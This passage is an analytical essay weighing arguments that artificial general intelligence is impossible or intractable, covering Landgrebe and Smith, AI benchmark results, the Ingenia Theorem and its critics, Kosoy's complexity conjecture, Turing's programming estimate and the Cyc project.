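The other theoretical objection comes from physics. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot meet his standard for quantum systems. If he is right, and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate a brain.

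Landgrebe and Smith point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the equations for the brain and the initial state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and would have to include the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these equations or could measure that state.

In this second reply, they concede an important point: "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". So they leave open that some program could behave like a brain, and deny only that people could find it. Their doubt is about what designers can do, although the book presents it as a limit on machines.

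The task also seems to require far less than measuring every particle. A simulation that started from a slightly different state would soon make different choices from the person it was based on, but it might still be as intelligent. Simon compares this with weather forecasting. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a typical one. Similarly, an AGI has to have human-level intelligence but doesn't have to replicate a particular person.

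Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. But every human life is also a single course of events, and people respond to events as they happen, without having predicted them. A simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones could do the same.

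### Impossible with today's mathematics, or with any

Landgrebe and Smith mainly use "impossible" to mean that a problem has no solution for purely mathematical reasons, as with the halting problem. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and claim that their argument covers any type of AI software anyone might invent.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) objects that Landgrebe and Smith never produce a proof like the one for the halting problem. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Their book argues that many existing methods fail, which supports only the claim about known mathematics. For the stronger claim, they argue that the necessary discovery would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and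 Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

He also doubts that their survey of methods is complete. The book says there are three types of mathematical logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport names three more. One of them is relevance logic, which AI researchers at his and Smith's university had used for about forty years.

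Perpetual motion is a poor comparison for a similar reason. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, but no known law limits how good a model of the brain can be. Landgrebe and Smith are inconsistent on this point in their 2026 paper. They still call AGI mathematically impossible, but they also refer to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models and say they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics. That would be a limit on human ability, like the one McGinn proposed for consciousness. A theorem about ergodicity cannot establish such a limit.

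### Whether builders need such a model

Rapaport also argues that an AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car that has fewer serious ones can be useful even if nobody can prove it will never crash. He thinks leaving things out of the model may be necessary, because a system that considered everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act.

Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument does not assume that a model must be perfect. This is fair, since their definition, which Simon quotes, counts a model as adequate if its errors make no difference to its purpose. They believe that people cannot build even a rough model of intelligence, since nobody can explain how a parrot finds food in a new situation. But allowing approximations makes it much harder to prove that no model could be good enough. Simon mentions that the equations for several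 bodies attracting one another generally have no exact solution, and that the bodies' motion can be chaotic. NASA nevertheless hit an asteroid 7 million miles away with a spacecraft and changed its course.

One of the book's examples of a complex phenomenon is turbulence, and Rapaport asks what it has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence. This matters only if thinking depends on the details of each eddy, and they give no reason to think it does.

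The third step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is that people need a predictive model before they can build anything that behaves like the brain. This is also doubtful. Rapaport points out that people build steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith's book counts among the systems nobody can fully analyse. Landgrebe and Smith have also remarked that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres. Engineers still build tyres, and test whether they are good enough.

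Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained neural network is itself a mathematical model, since it is in effect a very long formula. In that sense every program is a model, so an AGI would trivially need one. But then the fourth step, that people cannot build such models, means that people cannot write or train a program that does what a brain does, which is almost exactly what the argument is meant to prove. If "model" instead means something that lets scientists predict how a brain will behave, the fourth step is more plausible, but people may be able to build an AGI without such a model.

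The claim that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI also needs more support. Landgrebe and Smith observe that diseases and drugs that disturb only part of the brain can impair intelligent behaviour, so such behaviour depends on the whole system. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. A bird with damaged feathers may be unable to fly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

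### Whether people would pass the same test

If changing conditions defeated everything that learns from the past, they would defeat people too. A child learns from a limited number of experiences, and those lessons may not hold when she is an adult. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains can respond adequately to new situations "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence.

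They name the ability but don't explain why a program could not have it. As materialists, they believe that physical processes in the brain produce it. Evolution and the person's own experience did much to prepare those processes, even if nothing prepared her for this particular situation. If she copes by applying general methods to unfamiliar cases, a program might use the same methods. If she instead relies on some process that no computer could carry out, then mechanism is false, which they have already said they do not claim.

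Simon questions how well people cope with complex systems. Nobody can tell whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. He argues that much of the time people rely on rules of thumb, which are easy to compute but sometimes go badly wrong. People cannot master complex systems; they cope only in the sense of muddling through, and there is no obvious reason why a program would need an accurate model of the world to do the same.

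### Flawed benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith dispute a common reason for believing that AGI is possible, which is that AI systems keep doing better on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. They argue that the scores are unreliable because questions and answers leak into the training data, some tests contain mistakes, and developers tune their systems to the tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, on which leading systems scored nearly 80 per cent. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its researchers had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions.

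These are good reasons to distrust the benchmark, although memorised solutions inflate a model's score while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a later test that uses some unpublished code, on which leading models at first scored only about 23 per cent. They acknowledge that these scores were lower partly because the problems were longer and harder. They also acknowledge that bad benchmarks make high scores weaker evidence for AGI than people think, but do not show that AGI is impossible.

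They do, however, predict that if testers keep supplying new material that developers cannot optimise for, the results will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long messages that people send to chatbots contain sequences that nobody has written before. Recent mathematics is also evidence against it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems. If so, it cannot have copied the solutions from its training data, because nobody had found them.

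### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle new tasks, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark closer to what Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

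The testers score each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI system needed, then squaring the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent. No system can get more than 100 per cent. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch. Another early result also favoured Landgrebe and Smith. With a harness that people had designed for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game, but it scored zero on an unfamiliar one. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers between moves.)

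The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels.

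Settings like these can make a large difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran it with two similar features. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol's 7.8 per cent is Astra's 62.7 per cent, not the 99.9 per cent that some reports used. The higher score is still informative, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if nobody developed them for the test and all customers can use them.

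ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there is not yet enough evidence to call it that. The ARC-AGI-3 games may also be less new to the models than they look, because the format has been public since March and developers can train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private collection of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results may not apply to Astra, but they show why a single benchmark is not enough to judge how well a model handles new tasks.

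Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss ARC-AGI-3 in their paper, but they could accept Astra's score without giving up their main claim. Each game has fixed rules, so by their definition it is a logic system, and in their book they play down a computer's success at the board game Go for much the same reason. The scores are strong evidence against their prediction that machines cannot cope with new material, but weaker evidence about open-ended human affairs, where the rules can change and new people can join in. A better test would be to give an AI system and a person the same changing job for several months and compare their mistakes.

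## The argument that learning intelligence from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith did not calculate how much computing it would take to learn human intelligence from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), six researchers led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij offer a proof that the task is intractable. They accept mechanism for the sake of argument, so they grant that some program behaves as people do, but they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Their theorem holds for a certain mathematical problem, but there are good reasons to doubt that AI developers face that problem.

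### Problems that are hard in the worst case

Suppose a host must draw up a guest list that meets conditions such as "Ann must come, or Bob must come, or Carol must stay away". Each condition mentions three people, and a list meets it if at least one of its three parts is true. With three people there are only eight possible lists, so the host can try them all. Each extra person doubles the number of lists. With 50 people there are about 10<sup>15</sup>, and a computer that checked a million a second could take 36 years to check them all. With 60 people it could take more than 36,000 years.

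Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. They call a method fast if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. Checking a single list is fast in this sense, but trying every list is not. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, although nobody has proved it.

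NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A method counts as fast only if it is fast for every possible set of conditions, but many sets are easy. If each condition mentions only two people, for example, the host can solve the problem quickly even for a very long list. "Ann or Bob must come" means that if Ann stays away, Bob has to come, which may decide whether Carol comes. The host can follow these chains to check whether, for some person, coming leads to staying away and staying away leads to coming. Only then are the conditions impossible to satisfy.

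*10 quick takes about AGI* lists several ways around an NP-hard problem. A particular case may have a regularity that makes it easy, a rule of thumb or an approximate answer may be good enough, or people may not need to solve the problem at all. But for some NP-hard problems, even finding an approximate solution is NP-hard.

Training a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, who studied a network with only three units, two of which feed into the third. They proved that deciding whether such a network can classify a given set of examples without mistakes is NP-hard. Engineers still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. This does not contradict the theorem, because their data are not worst cases, they tolerate some mistakes, and they can use a much larger network than the smallest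 one that would work.

A proof of this kind may therefore not apply to AGI if the real cases are easier than the worst ones, or if a rough solution would be enough. It also may not apply if the same reasoning would rule out something that machines or children already learn.

### The task of Dr. Ingenia

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can observe what people do in as many situations as she has time for. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each observation is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* describes a situation and *b* is something a person did in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution D.

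Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows:

- Given: a whole number *K* and a way of sampling from D.
- Task: find a program of length at most *K*, for an algorithm *A*, that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr<sub>s∼D<sub>n</sub></sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and *A*(*s*) is what the algorithm does in situation *s*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> is the set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. *K* is the computer memory available for the program.

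The quantities δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) need only be "non-negligible". A function *f* is non-negligible if, for some number *d*, *f*(*n*) is at least 1/*n*<sup>d</sup> once *n* is large enough. Suppose that *n* is 100, both quantities are 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, and a quarter of all behaviours would be human-like. Ingenia then needs a program that behaves like a person in 25.01 per cent of situations, and her method has to find one only once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task this easy. They argue that if even this task is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

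### From a hard problem to AI-by-Learning

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. The input is a number *k* and a source of strings of *n* zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. One of two things is true, and the task is to find out which:

- Some efficient program of length at most *k* gives the right label every time.
- No program of length at most *k*, however slow, does noticeably better than guessing. It is right with a probability of at most 1/2 plus a tiny amount, which shrinks faster than 1/*n*<sup>d</sup> for any *d*.

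These possibilities are so different that it might seem easy to tell them apart. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that doing so is NP-hard. (His proof uses random choices, so the conclusion depends on the common belief that even programs that make random choices cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.) The argument then goes:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
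2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the learning method many times, test each program it produces on new strings, and keep the best one.
4. If a short perfect program exists, the best program will almost certainly do better than guessing. If none exists, it can't do noticeably better, because the method produces only programs of length at most *k*.
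5. The best program's score therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance, and every step was fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so AI-by-Learning has none either.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude from it that any attempt to learn human-like behaviour in situations of realistic complexity would need an astronomical amount of time and data, and that AI systems built in the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that look human until someone tests them carefully. They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that developers could not quickly build a mind piece by piece, because anyone who could quickly build and combine the pieces would have a fast method for building the whole.

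The paper mainly argues against the belief that AGI is inevitable and near. According to the paper, anyone who says that developers are bound to succeed must have a feasible procedure that provably finds an AGI. No developer has offered such a proof, and rising test scores are no substitute. But a developer can reasonably think that success is likely without such a proof.

### Whether human behaviour is a worst case

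In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes the second step of the proof, pointing out that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D describes how people behave. In the proof, Ingenia's method receives strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on these strings, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

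The appendix to the paper avoids this by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof is then valid, but it concerns a method that can learn almost anything from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to calculate but infeasible to learn. If D described human behaviour, the theorem would be about human-like AI, but nobody has proved that version.

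The proof requires only that a computer can draw samples from D quickly. Guerzhoy objects that human behaviour has far more structure than this. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have regular patterns. In an unlearnable distribution, each "behaviour" might be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly reverse it. Nobody has shown that people behave like that. Learning from people could be tractable even if learning from arbitrary data is not. Similarly, the host's particular list could be easy to solve even though 3-SAT is NP-hard, because each of her conditions might mention only two people, and a computer can solve lists of that kind quickly.

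This also undermines the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success, but harder by requiring her method to work for every D.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include outputs that no program could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down. If the data leave out something essential, the task becomes unnatural. For example, neither a program nor another person could predict the coded message that a spy will write with a secret random key. People may also mostly follow algorithms already published as computer code, which a learning program could study.

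He argues that the theorem gives no information about how hard human behaviour is to learn, because the proof uses no facts about human beings. He does not claim that learning it is easy. A suitable learning method may not exist, or people may never find it.

### The same proof applied to photographs

If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would work for other things too. Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to label these photographs should also be intractable, but in 2012 a neural network learned to do it well. By the same argument, even learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task, would be intractable.

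The 2012 network succeeded partly because it was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Researchers call a built-in assumption like this an inductive bias. No bias suits every possible set of data, but a learning program doesn't need one that does. Guerzhoy says that people may never discover the right bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

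Children raise a similar problem for the theorem. They learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, and van Rooij and colleagues allow that all the computations in a human mind may be tractable. If so, a child's brain is a feasible method for learning human behaviour. A child inherits a great deal from evolution, but the theorem is supposed to cover every learning method, including those with built-in knowledge. People also correct children and answer their questions. If that help makes the task feasible, engineers can give it to a machine as well.

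### A very low bar

The theorem applies even to programs that are only slightly better than chance, so it also answers the common objection to proofs of intractability that an approximate solution would be good enough. But if D describes ordinary conversation, existing programs already do better than chance. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so the chance of saying something human-like at random is practically zero. A program that answered every remark with "Sorry, could you say that again?" would do much better, since a person might say this in many situations.

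So if D describes conversation and *B*<sub>s</sub> contains whatever people might say, Ingenia's formal task is easy. Even the program that always asks the speaker to repeat themselves meets van Rooij and colleagues' low standard, so they cannot be right that existing AI systems necessarily fail to meet it for conversation. They could exclude this program with a stricter definition of human-like behaviour, but they would then need to prove that the new task is intractable for the distribution they have in mind.

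They also cite studies in which AI systems that seemed human-like made very different mistakes from people. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the conclusion about decoys in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The studies are evidence that those systems are poor models of the human mind, which matters to psychologists but matters less for AGI, because a machine could do the tasks that people do and still think and err differently. We would also expect an imperfect program to make odd mistakes whether or not the learning problem was intractable.

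### The limit on the program's length

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance depends on the limit *k*, and this dependence affects how much the theorem could show about engineering. In Hirahara's hard cases, a rule that gives the right labels is easy to find. If a short perfect program exists, it adds up the digits in certain positions of the string and gives the label 1 if the total is odd. Suppose the strings have three digits, and the samples include 100, 110 and 011, all with the label 1. The first sample shows that the first digit counts. The second digit can't count, because then the total for 110 would be even. The third digit must count, because otherwise the total for 011 would be zero. So the rule is to add the first and third digits.

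For longer strings, a computer can find a rule in much the same way, using a standard method for solving equations. But listing the digits that the rule uses may take more space than *k* allows. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits is easy, but deciding whether a small program could do the same job is NP-hard.

In these cases Ingenia could succeed if she had room for a longer program. AI developers don't need the shortest program that works, or anything close to it, although their computers' memory is limited. The theorem therefore does not show that learning stays hard when the engineer has memory to spare.

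Other results suggest that learning is intractable for some kinds of data. If there are ciphers that nobody can feasibly break, then no feasible method can learn to predict their output, however much memory it has. But ciphers are designed to make their output unpredictable. Human behaviour may include some data of this kind, such as a spy's encrypted messages, but a general intelligence would not need to predict it.

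### Kosoy's conjecture

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy makes a more tentative argument in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. She conjectures that people could not design an AGI from scratch because finding the program would take too long, although the program might run efficiently once found. Her argument covers every method of design, not only those that learn from human behaviour.

She treats design as an optimisation problem. Suppose there is a formula that gives every program a score for intelligence. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the first such formula, and Kosoy has a modified version.) The designer has to find a program with a high score. Kosoy conjectures that the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the program, so that each additional bit multiplies the work. She offers three reasons, which she presents as suggestive and not as proofs:

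- Mathematics seems to rule out "magic wands". A fast method for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP, and most experts believe that there is none. An AGI would also be a kind of magic wand, because people could hand all their other problems to it.
- An ideal method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that could have produced the data. No computer can carry it out in full. If each program may run for at most *T* steps, a computer can do it in roughly *T* × 2<sup>T</sup> steps, but even for *T* = 100 that is about 10<sup>32</sup>.
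- An AGI would probably need to estimate how likely unproved mathematical statements are to be true, and this problem also has connections with NP.

She conjectures that AGI programs have a high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity. This measure resembles the Kolmogorov complexity discussed earlier but also counts running time. An object's Levin–Kolmogorov complexity is the smallest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among all programs that output the object.

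One commenter objected that the logarithm makes time count for very little. A search of 2<sup>100</sup> steps is infeasible in practice but adds only 100 to the total, far less than the length of a typical program. The measure might therefore be low for a program that nobody could find. Another commenter pointed out that random strings have high Kolmogorov complexity but are easy to produce by tossing a coin. Producing one exact string this way would be hard, but a designer of AGI can use any program that works.

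### Evolution and observer selection

Kosoy saw that evolution poses a problem for her conjecture. Evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources, so the task can't be intractable unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky. She suggests that it was. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and only the planets where intelligence evolved have observers. Because of this observer-selection effect, observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however small the chance was.

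On planets where several very unlikely steps all happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time. Kosoy notes that Earth may lose its trees in about 0.6 billion years and its oceans in 1.1 billion, so people did not appear suspiciously early. It is harder to explain why the decisive step seems to have come between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans. A step that unlikely should usually follow a long wait, and those ancestors had not existed for long.

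She answers that intelligence has two parts. Natural selection can improve the "easy" part in the ordinary way. The "hard" part contains most of the complexity and appeared by sheer luck. Before the hard part appeared, our ancestors had a crude substitute that worked in a narrow range of cases. Once the hard part appeared, natural selection quickly adapted the easy part to use it. The long wait for the hard part might have begun with the evolution of hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago.

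If this is correct, people could still copy the hard part from the human brain and improve the easy part. Kosoy expected superhuman intelligence to come from this kind of reverse engineering. After a reader directed her to a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, she called her treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified". She also said she was more confident that a hard step existed than that it came after the chimpanzees.

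One commenter noted that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are fairly intelligent, though not closely related to humans. If several lineages reached that level separately, reaching it can't have taken extraordinary luck, so the lucky step must lie in the fairly narrow range between these animals and people. Another commenter pointed out that every normal pregnancy starts a process that builds a human brain from a few tens of thousands of genes. Luck may explain why that process exists, but it works reliably and people can study it. Kosoy could accept this point, since she thinks people should copy the brain, but it makes the hard part seem more achievable.

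If the observer-selection argument works, it removes an objection to her conjecture by explaining how evolution could have succeeded at an intractable task. But it is not evidence that the task is intractable, because observers would also find that evolution had succeeded if the task had been easy.

### Real tasks and rough solutions

Several commenters doubted that worst cases matter for intelligence. AI programs often tackle problems that are NP-hard in general but manageable in the forms that occur in practice. Delivery companies, for example, plan good routes through hundreds of towns without finding the shortest one. Kosoy replied that computer scientists also have a theory of problems that are hard on average, and theorems showing that some problems are hard even to approximate. That is true, but she would need to show that designing an AGI is one of those problems. She agrees that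 the designer does not need the best possible program, but her conjecture does not quantify how hard it is to find one about as good as a person.

She also accepted that the resources needed to design an AGI might grow exponentially and the task still be feasible at the human level. Exponential growth makes a task infeasible only beyond a certain size, as the guest list with three people shows. Likewise, if the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would show that the resources needed for learning eventually outgrow every fixed power of *n*, but not that they are already out of reach for the situations people deal with.

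Another reader asked why Kosoy's reasons would not also rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects, which people had already built. She answered that such programs are narrow, whereas people find patterns and solve problems in an enormous variety of fields. But an AGI only has to match people, who can't solve large instances of 3-SAT or break good ciphers.

A child inherits a learning system and does not have to design one, so children are not a counterexample to Kosoy's argument. Recent AI systems are better evidence against it. In the discussion, she gave proving mathematical theorems as an example of creative work at which narrow AI fails. Trained models have since solved research problems in mathematics and learned the rules of unfamiliar games. They may still lack abilities that a general intelligence needs, and those may be much harder to produce. But observer selection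 can't explain the progress so far, because people would still be here to observe the result if AI developers had failed, whereas nobody could have asked how people evolved if they hadn't.

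## How far writing knowledge by hand has gone

If machines could not learn what people know, people might still write it down for them. No theorem shows this is impossible. If some program is a general intelligence, its text is finite, and a person could in principle type it. So whether people can write an AGI's knowledge line by line depends on how much there is to write, how fast they can write it, and whether they know what to write. The most persistent attempt has been a project called Cyc, which began in 1984.

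### Turing's sixty programmers

In 1950, Turing estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. He based this on how much a brain can store, which others had put at between 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that visual memories filled most of the space. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> digits to hold a convincing conversation, half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His estimate assumes that the programmers work almost every day of the year. With 250 working days a year, the job would need eighty people.

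His assumption about speed is weaker. A thousand digits a day was his rate for ordinary programming, where, as he wrote, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of what the machine is doing at each moment. Nobody has such a picture of how to hold a conversation. The sixty programmers would have had to work out what to write, and his estimate included no time for that.

Turing proposed instead to program only a child's mind and then teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The programmer would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

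Turing had already taught a simple machine a few things by reward and punishment, though he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also saw that this method would not be enough, because each reward or punishment conveys at most one bit of information. A teacher who gave one every second, day and night, would need about 32 years to convey 10<sup>9</sup> bits. The teacher therefore needs a faster way to communicate, such as a language for stating facts and giving orders. Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logic built in.

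Lovelace's remark that Babbage's machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do seemed to rule out a machine that learns as a pupil does. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew of, but had not shown that no machine could learn. Some critics restate her objection as the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not simply come from what he had been taught. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was sometimes because he had calculated carelessly. His better point was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Even if people write every rule in a program, the program can reach conclusions that none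 of them foresaw.

### The plan for Cyc

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc at a research corporation in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wanted to fix a weakness of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors. These systems often did well in their own field but failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. A person facing an unforeseen problem falls back on common sense or on an analogy with something else she knows. Lenat and colleagues thought that AI researchers already understood enough to give a program the same resources, but that nobody had done the work.

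They planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with the common sense that its authors expected readers to have. They would begin with about 400 articles, each of a different type, and follow the same steps for each one:

1. Translate the article's facts into a "frame", a record with named slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had slots for its colour, its ingredients and the processes that use it.
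2. Move each fact to the most general frame for which it is true. Most of what they wrote about irrigation turned out to be true of transport in general.
3. Add the facts that a reader needs in order to understand the article, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, or that factories make things worth more than the materials they use up.
4. Add whatever connects one sentence to the next.
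5. Ask the system questions that a reader of the article could answer, and supply whatever knowledge it turns out to lack.

The fourth step could require surprisingly detailed explanation. A reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To explain why the news would reach him, the team had to write down that people publicise what famous people do, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that people enjoy being the first to pass on important news.

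A larger staff would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. For example, they would write the entry for Britannia metal by editing a copy of the entry for pewter. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day. They estimated the total effort at about 150 person-years over roughly a decade.

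They also described what failure would look like. In 1985, each new article still required dozens of new frames of common sense. They guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one new frame for every ten articles. They wrote that if the number did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense.

### What forty years of work produced

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken about a hundred person-years. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the staff had written about a million assertions by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts, and that Cyc had inferred millions more. The handwritten assertions come to about forty per person per working day. Lenat does not say how many new pieces of common sense each article now required, and he calls the exact number of assertions unimportant. One rule, that two professions are unrelated unless one is a branch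 of the other, saved the staff from writing a million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons".

Cyc could do some useful things with this knowledge. One prototype checked personnel records and flagged employees who were listed as hired before they were born. Lenat also described how Cyc could help a word processor catch a typo that is itself a correctly spelled word, as when a boy rests his toes on a warm wooden "sock" instead of a dock.

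However, these applications were supposed to be by-products. The larger plan was that people would give Cyc enough common sense by hand for it to then learn by itself, mainly by reading. Lenat had expected this to begin in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 he wrote that the project was approaching that point. Twenty-one years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Lucid, a company selling Cyc's knowledge to businesses. Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that would find patients for clinical studies from requests in ordinary English and explain its choices step by step. Staff had to add new medical knowledge to make this possible.

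Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the summary of Yuxi Liu's history of the project. Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concludes that Cyc failed as an attempt at general intelligence, because the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came. The figures are estimates for a private company, but they are consistent with each other, working out at a plausible 100,000 dollars per person-year. By these figures, Cyc took about thirteen times as much labour as the original plan for the encyclopedia, and two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years that Turing's sixty programmers would have worked.

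People disagree about why Cyc fell short. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that an AI must have a great deal of knowledge about the world built in, but thinks Cyc showed that expressing this knowledge takes more than logic. Others emphasise that the problem is hard for everyone. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that AI had made great advances in many areas but extremely slow progress on common sense. Davis and Marcus (2015) give examples of what a program would need to know, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

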